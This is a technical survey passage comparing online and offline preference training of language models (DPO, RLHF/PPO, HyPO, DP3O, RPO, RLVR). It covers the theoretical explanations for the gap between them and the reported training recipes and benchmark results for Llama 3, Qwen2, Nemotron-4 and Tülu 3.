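*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle in terms of information theory. Under the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a dataset can yield more information than the dataset contains, so fitting a reward model to the preference pairs can lose information but can't add any. Sampling from the policy doesn't add any either, because the reward model already determines the best policy through a formula, although nobody could evaluate that formula over every possible text.

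They also prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy under ideal conditions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. Every reward function then has the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Fitting the reward model means finding the π whose log-ratios best explain the preference pairs, which is what DPO does. The reinforcement-learning stage then maximises this reward minus the KL penalty, and by the DPO algebra the maximising policy is π itself.

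This holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers. But it assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum and, when there is a reference model, that the policy can represent that optimum.

In practice, Swamy and colleagues found a gap when they trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline runs used DPO on human comparisons. For the online runs, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. They call this online DPO, but it is a single round of iterative DPO. Both used the same settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online runs had a higher win rate, and the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. A round of online training also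 improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human data.

At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore fail in practice.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trace the gap to answers that the data covers poorly. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and define two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant C_global such that, for every policy, prompt and answer,

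π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_global

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so C_global must be at least 1 divided by that answer's probability. The vocabulary in the earlier example allows more than 10^510 hundred-token answers, so at least one must have a probability below 10^−510. A language model with that vocabulary satisfies global coverage only if C_global is greater than 10^510.

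Local coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant C_local, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε.

The two conditions lead to different guarantees. Suppose a method's learned reward has a mean squared error of e on the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one:

- for offline DPO, by a multiple of C_global · √e;
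- for RLHF, by a multiple of C_local · √e.

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose the reference model gives only two of three possible answers, and DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), is 0.01 too low for both. With β = 0.1, each of these answers gets e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 10% goes to the third answer. The reference model never gives that answer, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, even though DPO has learned the reward almost perfectly on the answers in its data. Both this counterexample and an earlier one by Xu and colleagues rely on an answer with zero reference probability, but a language model never assigns zero probability to an answer. If the third answer had a reference probability of 10^−100, it would add about 22 to the divergence.

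RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's scores are bounded between −R and R. The best policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. Its average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference model can be at most 2R/β. The assumption of bounded scores is reasonable because developers often clip or rescale rewards during PPO. DPO's implied reward has no similar limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way with an unbounded reward model.

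RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it can also be too weak to be useful. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy's divergence from the reference model can reach 20. A policy within that limit could give an answer 10% of the time even if the reference model gave it about 10^87 times less often.

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective, called the reverse KL, is an average over the policy's own answers, so measuring or reducing it requires samples from the policy. The forward KL is an average over the reference model's answers, which a fixed dataset can supply. Offline DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on recorded answers, so its loss doesn't reflect a large divergence on other answers.

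Song and colleagues turned this into Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs and adds an estimate of the reverse KL, weighted by λ. The estimate uses new answers generated by the policy. These answers aren't labelled, so HyPO needs no reward model or value model. The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

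| Policy | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Because the new answers are unlabelled, these gains are good evidence that a penalty on the model's own answers helps by itself. The gains on general chat were smaller. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's had in earlier work, so DPO's lack of this penalty doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

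In a newer version of the theory, coverage improves during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, showed that each sufficiently large round of on-policy DPO brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next round's comparisons more informative. To get within a distance ε of the target, on-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), while any method that has only samples from the starting model needs, in the worst case, a number proportional to 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

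The proof assumes that the class of policies is simple and includes the target, and that true preferences determine the labels in every round. New labels of this kind add information, so the result helps explain why developers benefit from collecting fresh judgements, but not why online training learns more from existing ones.

### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a model can judge routes once it has learned that those reaching the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, but to produce such a route it must learn which way to turn at every point.

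On this account, a good reward function for many tasks is fairly simple, so a reward model can learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but imply complicated and implausible rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would match RLHF if it could search only the smaller set, provided the policy can represent the reward model's optimum. But they know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by fitting a reward model first.

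This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which is about what the models can express. A large network can express complicated functions, but training tends to find simple ones first. DPO also has a harder task because the policy must learn a probability for every token. How good a token is depends on how the answer is likely to continue, so the policy has to learn about possible continuations as well as the quality of finished answers.

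Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved a version of this for a task with two-token answers. Suppose an answer has d features, only k of them affect the reward, and there are n comparisons. The reward model's error can shrink as k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only as d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires a fitting method that looks for rewards with few relevant features, which ordinary training doesn't explicitly do. But in experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward when there were few comparisons.

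Swamy and colleagues first checked whether judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better. They then tested two tasks in which judging an answer should be little or no easier than producing one.

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little text to plan, choosing the words should be about as hard as judging them. A round of online training after offline DPO improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
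- **Matching a reference summary.** The researchers replaced the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Judging this properly requires knowing the reference text, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement. Another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached its limit.

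These are the most direct tests of the explanation, and both came out as it predicted. But other explanations could predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset can cover them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts, and online training shouldn't help much when the reward model is poor.

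Another result fits this explanation less well. In the main experiment, the human-labelled summaries came from several models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, online training from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO. Both methods were then learning from the SFT model's summaries, and the reward model gave no advantage. Online training helped only when it started from the DPO-trained model and used that model's new summaries. This suggests that the source of the summaries matters, as well as how they are judged.

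The advantage of a reward model also depends on what each model can represent. Shi and colleagues analysed the case of unlimited data.

| What the models can represent | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| The true reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO can't always catch up |
| The best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
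| Neither, but both can express the same rewards | RLHF matches offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |

The GPT-2 experiments broadly followed this pattern. RLHF performed better with a perfect reward model and half of the policy's layers frozen, while online DPO performed better when the policy was unfrozen and the reward model was weakened.

### Separate and built-in preference models

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that much of the benefit of iterative DPO comes from its explicit preference model, a separate network that gives each answer a single score, as in RLHF. DPO also trains what they call an implicit preference model, because the policy's log-ratios imply a reward for every answer.

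The experiments trained Pythia 2.8B on about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the true preferences and judged the results. The explicit preference model started from the same SFT model as the policies and learned from the same pairs. It predicted preferences more accurately than the DPO-trained policy and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

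Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) was intended to give offline training the same benefit. The explicit model estimates how likely people are to prefer the chosen answer in each recorded pair, and the policy learns from a weighted mixture of that probability and the original label. If the policy learns from the estimate alone, the loss for a pair with a predicted preference of 70% is lowest when the policy's margin is 0.85, whereas the loss in plain DPO keeps falling as the margin grows.

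The table gives the results for labels with no added noise. The average combines win rates against the SFT model and against the chosen answers in the dataset.

| Method | Against SFT model | Against chosen answers | Average | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.2% | – |
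| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Each iterative round used only a third of the prompts, which may be why the first round achieved so little.

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. That is generous, since DP3O closed only half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO. Against the chosen answers, it was still 7.9 points behind. But it took 42% less time than iterative DPO, so it may be a good choice when compute is limited. Zhang and colleagues also say, more cautiously, that iterative methods may perform better in some settings.

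In a follow-up test, iterative DPO scored 66.8% when the policy's own implicit preferences were used to choose the pairs and 72.7% when the explicit model was used. Offline DPO had scored 63.3%, so new answers helped even without the explicit model, which added another 5.9 points. Running DP3O in rounds also raised its score, from 68.0% to 74.3%. The experiment covers only one small dataset, and the true preferences came from the same kind of reward model, which may favour an explicit model.

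There are two competing explanations for why explicit reward models are more accurate than implicit ones. Zhang and colleagues think implicit models are too flexible. When they assigned the training labels at random, a DPO-trained model memorised almost all of them, while an explicit model with the same underlying network did not. The explicit model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters, compared with about 103 million in the language model's. This also suggests that the equivalence theorem's main condition, that both models can represent the same rewards, doesn't hold in practice.

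Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, instead blame implicit reward models' reliance on superficial cues in the wording. They trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four ways of expressing agreement to four ways of expressing disagreement. When they paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. An explicit model scores an answer from the model's hidden state, which tends to reflect the answer's meaning, whereas an implicit model scores the exact tokens. Making one token more likely can make another with a similar meaning less likely, much as in the earlier examples of likelihood displacement.

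With real preference data, explicit models again handled paraphrases and translations better than implicit models. But when both kinds were trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, implicit models did about as well or better.

Razin and colleagues also dispute the idea that implicit reward models judge poorly because they must also learn to write good answers. They prove that a policy's implied reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of m while the probability of writing a correct answer rises by at most a factor of e^(m/β). With m = β = 0.1, a model that solved a problem once in a million attempts could learn to judge solutions perfectly and still solve it fewer than three times in a million.

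They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never wrote a correct route.

This is strong evidence against one reason for expecting implicit models to judge poorly. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues' explanation as a whole, because they want to explain why online training produces better answers, and the test did not include online training. They would also expect offline training on a task like this to produce a policy that judges well but writes badly.

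### Where the explanations conflict

In Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data test, an offline learner received an online run's pairs out of order and did much worse than the online learner on most datasets. All three explanations have trouble explaining this result. A separate preference model had labelled the pairs in both runs, so a simpler or more accurate judge can't explain the difference. Coverage over the whole run can't explain it either, because both learners saw the same answers.

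The KL part of the coverage theory may explain it better. Losses such as DPO and IPO compare the policy with the reference model only on the answers in each batch. In an online run, the policy has just written those answers. After shuffling, the policy may no longer give them, so nothing limits how far its current answers drift from the reference model. The simple-reward explanation could also hold if shuffling prevents the policy from reaching the reward model's optimum. But fresh samples would then be important for reaching that optimum, beyond what the reward model contributes.

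Swamy and colleagues doubt that samples help in this way. The samples might make the optimum easier to find without adding information, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the original ones allow only one solution. To test this, the researchers used almost three times as many prompts for online training, but the results barely improved. This doesn't contradict the shuffling result, because the extra prompts added samples from the same stage of training, whereas shuffling changes which stage the samples come from.

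They also give several reasons to doubt that a missing KL penalty explains the whole gap. HyPO adds the penalty and still falls short of online methods, and some successful offline methods, such as SimPO, have no reference model. A gap also remained between their own offline and online runs, which used the same form of regularisation. This last point is less decisive than it appears, because the online runs applied the same formula to summaries the model had just written, which should help according to the coverage theory.

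The explanations could all be partly right, because they concern different parts of training. An explicit reward model may judge new answers better than the policy could. Training on fresh samples then applies those judgements, and the KL penalty, to answers the policy currently gives. The information-theoretic argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the limit on what a perfect learner could extract from the comparisons, and real training extracts much less.

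### What could separate them

One useful experiment would repeat the shuffled-data test with HyPO's penalty added. If online training helps mainly by controlling the KL divergence, the penalty should restore most of the performance lost through shuffling. If the penalty doesn't do this, the order of the labelled pairs must matter for some other reason.

Researchers could also repeat the two-word summary test with a dataset that deliberately omits many good summaries. The gap between online and offline training should return if the coverage theory is right, but stay small if the gap depends only on the difficulty of judging.

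A third option is to collect many more human comparisons without changing which models write the answers. Swamy and colleagues expect this to close the gap eventually, because with enough comparisons the policy would learn directly what it otherwise learns through the reward model. They saw no sign of this in the summarisation data, and suspect that even the full dataset is far too small. If poor coverage is the main cause, extra comparisons should help much less, because the same models would keep leaving out the same answers.

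## Iterative DPO in the model reports of 2024

Most of the 2024 experiments that compared online with offline training used fairly small models. That summer, Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team and NVIDIA described how they had trained much larger models, the biggest with 405 billion parameters. All three had used DPO and followed it with further rounds or stages of preference training.

The developers' reports are good evidence of what they did but weaker evidence that it helped, because a developer can describe a method and give a reason for it without publishing a comparison with the alternative.

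| Model | Method | Stated reason | Published comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds, each ending with DPO on recent pairs | Recent pairs are closer to the policy, and DPO did better than PPO with less compute | None with figures |
| Qwen2 | Offline DPO, then online DPO | A reward model gives immediate feedback | None |
| Nemotron-4 340B | DPO, then three passes of a related method | DPO overfitted and ignored how much better the chosen answer was | Scores after each stage |

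### A round of Llama 3 training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a round with five steps:

1. Annotators talked to several recent models and, at each turn, compared answers from two of them.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best recent model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and on other, mostly synthetic, data.
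5. Meta trained the resulting SFT model with DPO, mainly on the latest comparisons.

Each round of fine-tuning started from the pretrained model, so improvements carried over to the next round through the data, not the weights. Anthropic's weekly cycle in 2022 had worked in a similar way.

Meta trained the reward model on old and new comparisons but used only the latest batches for DPO. Its reason was that recent data "conforms better to the distribution of the policy model" being trained, which is the distribution-shift argument applied to its own flagship model.

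The pairs were still only roughly on-policy, because they came from several models with different training data and strengths, all older than the SFT model trained on them. Step 4 probably brought the pairs closer to on-policy by training the SFT model to imitate answers from the previous round's best model. The pairs were probably further off-policy for the smaller models. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space that Meta collected annotations with its largest model and passed them on to the others.

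Annotators also used a four-point scale to rate how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. Meta kept only pairs in the top two categories, much as other developers pair the best answer with the worst. About 82% of the comparisons covered general English and 7% covered coding. Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons.

Meta set β to 0.1 and made two changes to the DPO loss. First, it excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of an answer. These tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so the loss pushes the probability of the same token up in one answer and down in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict caused some models to repeat the ends of their answers or stop abruptly. Second, citing Pang and colleagues, Meta added the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep chosen answers from becoming less likely.

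Meta was more explicit about old data for its unreleased experimental image models. It dropped batches of comparisons that had become too off-policy, for example because the underlying pretrained model had changed. It also moved the reference model gradually towards the policy during DPO, and human evaluators preferred the results to those with a fixed reference. Xu and colleagues had made a similar change to PPO.

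Fresh samples did not always help. When Meta fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter model on code it had written itself, the model did not improve and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the generated programs through error checks and tests, prompted the model to correct failures, and kept only the examples that passed. This was supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, but it suggests that a large model gains little from training on its own output without an external check.

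### Meta's reasons for choosing DPO over PPO

Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3. It reported, without giving figures, that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions such as "answer in three paragraphs".

Meta had used PPO to train the last version of Llama 2. It trained the first two Llama 3 models, released in April with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with both PPO and DPO (Meta, 2024). The July report covers the updated Llama 3.1 models, and its recipe has no PPO stage. Meta thus dropped PPO and kept DPO, even though it knew how to run PPO at scale and academic comparisons mostly favoured PPO.

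The two findings may be compatible. Most of those comparisons tested offline DPO, whereas Meta refreshed its pairs every round, and in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test iterative DPO came much closer to PPO than offline DPO did. PPO's results also depend heavily on tuning, and Meta didn't describe how it had tuned PPO or report any scores. Its statement shows that DPO was the better choice for its team and budget, but is weak evidence of which method would win with equal effort.

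Convenience also mattered. In his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert quotes a member of the Llama 3 team who said that the simple loop had performed best and was easy to reproduce. Separate groups could work on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same loop. Lambert himself thought in 2024 that DPO scales more easily but that online reinforcement learning could ultimately achieve better results, and that developers had mostly chosen their algorithms for simplicity.

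He also gives two practical reasons for training in rounds. Annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches, and a developer that trains in a series of small runs can find problems before it has spent its whole budget. He estimates, partly from rumours, that Meta spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data. Neither reason depends on distribution shift, so Meta might have trained in rounds even if fresh samples had made no difference to DPO.

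Training in rounds also let Meta track its progress. According to Scialom, annotators for the next round would compare an answer from the old model with one from the new, so Meta could use the same labels to train the next model and to measure how often the latest one won. He said the benefits of more preference data had not yet levelled off.

### Offline, then online DPO in Qwen2

Meta paid people to compare answers in every round. The Qwen team wanted to minimise human annotation, and its online stage relied on a reward model.

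According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the team first fine-tuned its models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters, on more than 500,000 examples, then ran DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. Next came an online stage, in which the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO. The team repeated this in what it called episodes. The report does not define an episode's length, so the scheme could have been anything from iterative to fully online DPO. It also does not give the number of pairs used in either stage.

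Some of the fixed pairs came from people ranking answers from Qwen models of different sizes, and others came from automatic checks that separated correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The team didn't explain why it put the offline stage first. One possible benefit is that a small model could learn from larger models' answers, which it would rarely have written itself during the online stage.

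Qwen2 shows that a major developer thought online DPO was worth the effort, but the report has no scores for a model that skipped either stage, so it doesn't show how much online DPO added.

The team did publish separate evidence for the part of the recipe that addressed the "alignment tax", the loss of existing abilities during preference training. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, first tried averaging the weights of a DPO-trained model with those of the SFT model it started from. This restored the lost abilities but removed much of the improvement in chat. Raising β had a similar trade-off.

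They therefore moved the merging into training. At each step, their method changes the weights by

(1 − α) · F(DPO update) + α · F(SFT weights − pretrained weights)

The second difference is the change SFT made to the model. F keeps a random selection of entries and sets the others to zero, and α controls how strongly training pushes the weights in the direction SFT moved them. Suppose SFT raised a weight by 0.02 and the next DPO update would lower it by 0.001. With α = 0.01, and if F keeps both entries, the weight falls by 0.00099 − 0.0002 = 0.00079. The update still moves the weight in the same direction as DPO, but it is smaller where it would undo SFT's change.

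Lu and colleagues found that this did better overall than ordinary DPO training or merging the models afterwards, across 12 benchmarks of basic abilities and two chat tests. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters offline on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The results support the merging step, but the study didn't include an online stage or a model as large as Qwen2's biggest.

### Repeated passes in Nemotron-4 340B

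NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes preference training in which over 98% of the data was synthetic. People annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for preference training.

NVIDIA generated the first set of this data with Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B and used it to train an early version of Nemotron-4, which then generated better data for the next version. Pretraining continued in parallel, so each new set of data was also used to train a stronger base model. The improvement between versions therefore cannot be credited to the data alone.

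NVIDIA built its preference pairs by having several intermediate models answer each prompt, though some harder pairs used only the best model's answers. It used a checker to label answers where it could. For the rest, it first used a prompted language model as the judge, then switched to its own reward model. On a test of pairs that are hard to tell apart, where guessing would be right half the time, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted judge 54%.

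The first preference stage was one pass of DPO over 160,000 pairs. NVIDIA saw likelihood displacement, in which chosen and rejected answers both became steadily less likely, even when the chosen ones were good. Longer training also improved some scores at the expense of others. NVIDIA added a small SFT term to keep the policy close to the data, and noted that this was especially useful because the reference model had not generated the pairs.

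It then switched to a new method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). DPO uses only the order of two answers, so it can push down a rejected answer that was almost as good as the chosen one. RPO also uses the size of the gap between their reward-model scores. The policy's margin, β times the difference in log-ratios, should match that gap:

β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) ≈ r(chosen) − r(rejected)

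In the earlier train example, the scores of answers A and D differed by 2.3, and those of B and C by 0.1. DPO pushes both margins wider without limit, while RPO fits them to 2.3 and 0.1. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later showed that many existing offline methods are special cases of this approach.

NVIDIA ran RPO three times on a set of 300,000 pairs. Each pass started from the previous pass's model and used it as the reference.

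| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | RPO, pass 1 | RPO, pass 2 | RPO, pass 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (chat) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

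DPO changed the scores little, and most of the improvement came in the first pass of RPO. That pass changed the loss, nearly doubled the number of pairs, relaxed the filter on chosen answers and reduced the SFT term, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one change. The large gain on IFEval calls for particular caution because NVIDIA built some of its training prompts from that benchmark's instruction templates.

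NVIDIA describes replacing only the starting model and the reference between passes and doesn't mention sampling new pairs, though some, including Lambert, count the later passes as rounds of iterative training. Repeating RPO on the same pairs can still change the policy, because replacing the reference each time has much the same effect as lowering β. The small gains in the second and third passes could therefore come from a weaker penalty, so they are not evidence that fresh samples help.

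### A comparison with reinforcement learning

NVIDIA published a more direct test that October. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared three versions of offline DPO with PPO and REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that is older and simpler than PPO. It started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training.

All three DPO versions improved the model on MT-Bench and the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, and the best of them was the one that accounted for how strongly annotators preferred an answer. But none beat either reinforcement-learning method on any of the three chat tests. Ordinary DPO scored 8.66 on MT-Bench and 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.74 and 43.8% for PPO.

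NVIDIA's result, reported with figures, is the opposite of Meta's. But NVIDIA compared PPO with DPO on fixed pairs, whereas Meta had used recent ones. NVIDIA did not include iterative or online DPO, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fresh samples and how much from the different algorithm.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

There is much less evidence about closed models. The OpenAI and Anthropic papers described earlier date from 2022, before DPO existed, so they can't show what either company did after 2023. Google's researchers produced some of the strongest evidence for online training, including the studies by Guo, Tang and their colleagues, but they ran those experiments on small research models and did not describe how Google trains Gemini.

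Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 as using many stages of RLHF. This is a summary by well-informed outsiders, not a disclosure by the companies.

None of this evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google relied on offline DPO for a flagship model. Any of them may have used it without saying so, but no documentation supports the claim that they moved away from it. That claim fits open-weight developers better, since Hugging Face and Mistral AI both released models trained with offline DPO in 2023. But it doesn't fit Meta, which came to iterative DPO from PPO and rejection sampling, or Qwen2, which kept its offline stage.

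Apple disclosed more about the models behind its Apple Intelligence features. According to Lambert in Interconnects, it trained them over several rounds of RLHF, using its own reinforcement-learning algorithm and rejection sampling with answers from many models.

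## Pipelines that combine DPO with PPO or GRPO

In mid-2024, Meta and the Qwen team used DPO as the last stage of preference training. Within a few months, the Qwen team and others were adding a reinforcement-learning stage after DPO, usually with PPO or GRPO. In these pipelines, each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, whereas HyPO mixes fixed pairs and new samples within a single training step.

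The usual argument for having both stages is that they suit different goals. People can say which of two letters they prefer, but no simple program can score a letter, so DPO handles style, tone and general helpfulness. A program can check a calculation or run a test, so reinforcement learning can let the model try many solutions and reward the correct ones. Published scores only partly support this division, since DPO raised several models' scores on a mathematics benchmark more than reinforcement learning did. One developer also assigned the goals the opposite way round.

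### The three stages of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is the best-documented early example, because the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released its data and code along with the models in November 2024. It starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe three training stages:

1. SFT on about 940,000 prompts.
2. DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one.
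3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the paper coined, on about 30,000 prompts.

The RLVR prompts come from GSM8K, the MATH set of competition problems, and instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A program gives each of the model's answers a reward of 10 if it is correct and 0 if not. PPO then maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty.

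For the DPO stage, four models drawn at random from a pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen answer, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected answer. In 19,444 pairs, which the paper calls on-policy, Tülu's own SFT model wrote one of the two answers. These make up about 7% of the smaller model's pairs and 6% of the 70-billion-parameter model's, so the DPO data was mostly off-policy. The data also stayed fixed during training.

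Lambert and colleagues tested whether the model's own answers helped by building three datasets from the same prompts. One used only other models' answers, one included an answer from an early SFT model in every pair, and one mixed the two. Including the SFT model's answers raised the average score after DPO, which agrees with the earlier evidence for on-policy data. But another model still wrote the second answer in each pair, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the policy wrote both answers, or if new pairs replaced the old ones during training.

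### What each stage added

The table gives Tülu 3's scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The averages cover slightly different benchmarks for the largest model.

| Benchmark | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
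| IFEval (instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

The chat scores fit the usual division, since DPO raised them by 19 to 23 points and RLVR by less than 2, but most of the mathematics scores don't. DPO raised the smallest model's MATH score by 10.5 points, even though the preference pairs reflected GPT-4o's ratings and not a check of the answers, and RLVR raised it by 1.7. The exception was the 405-billion-parameter model, whose MATH score fell by 3.5 points with DPO and then rose by 7.4 with 75 steps of RLVR on MATH problems alone.

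It is unclear how much of DPO's gain on MATH reflects better mathematics. On DeepMind Mathematics, which Lambert and colleagues did not look at during development, the smallest model scored 32.3 after SFT, 33.0 after DPO and 35.4 after RLVR. The researchers think formatting is the main reason for the difference between the two tests. The models had learned to write in LaTeX, a typesetting notation that MATH often requires, and they kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their working and with the program that extracts answers. DPO's gain in instruction-following carried over better to a new set of constraints, on which the same model scored 17.6 after SFT, 23.9 after DPO and 24.3 after RLVR.

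Stage-by-stage scores also favour whichever stage comes first. If DPO and RLVR can both teach a skill, DPO gets the credit because it leaves less for RLVR to improve. Separating their effects requires a run that skips DPO, which Olmo 3 later reported.

RLVR also used over six times as much compute as DPO, for a smaller gain. DPO on the smallest model took 10 hours on eight GPUs and added 4.1 points, while the RLVR run took 65 hours on eight GPUs and added 0.4. These times exclude writing and judging the preference pairs.

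### PPO and online DPO in the Tülu 3 experiments

Lambert and colleagues also tried PPO for the preference stage, training a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and running PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours.

The researchers trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and say that more tuning or compute might well have improved PPO. In an earlier test on UltraFeedback, the SFT model averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO 55.2, and two PPO runs 54.5 and 55.5. A version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on its settings, and the team used this version for the final models. The team's results support DPO as the lower-compute choice for preference data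 but provide little evidence about which method would perform better after equal tuning.

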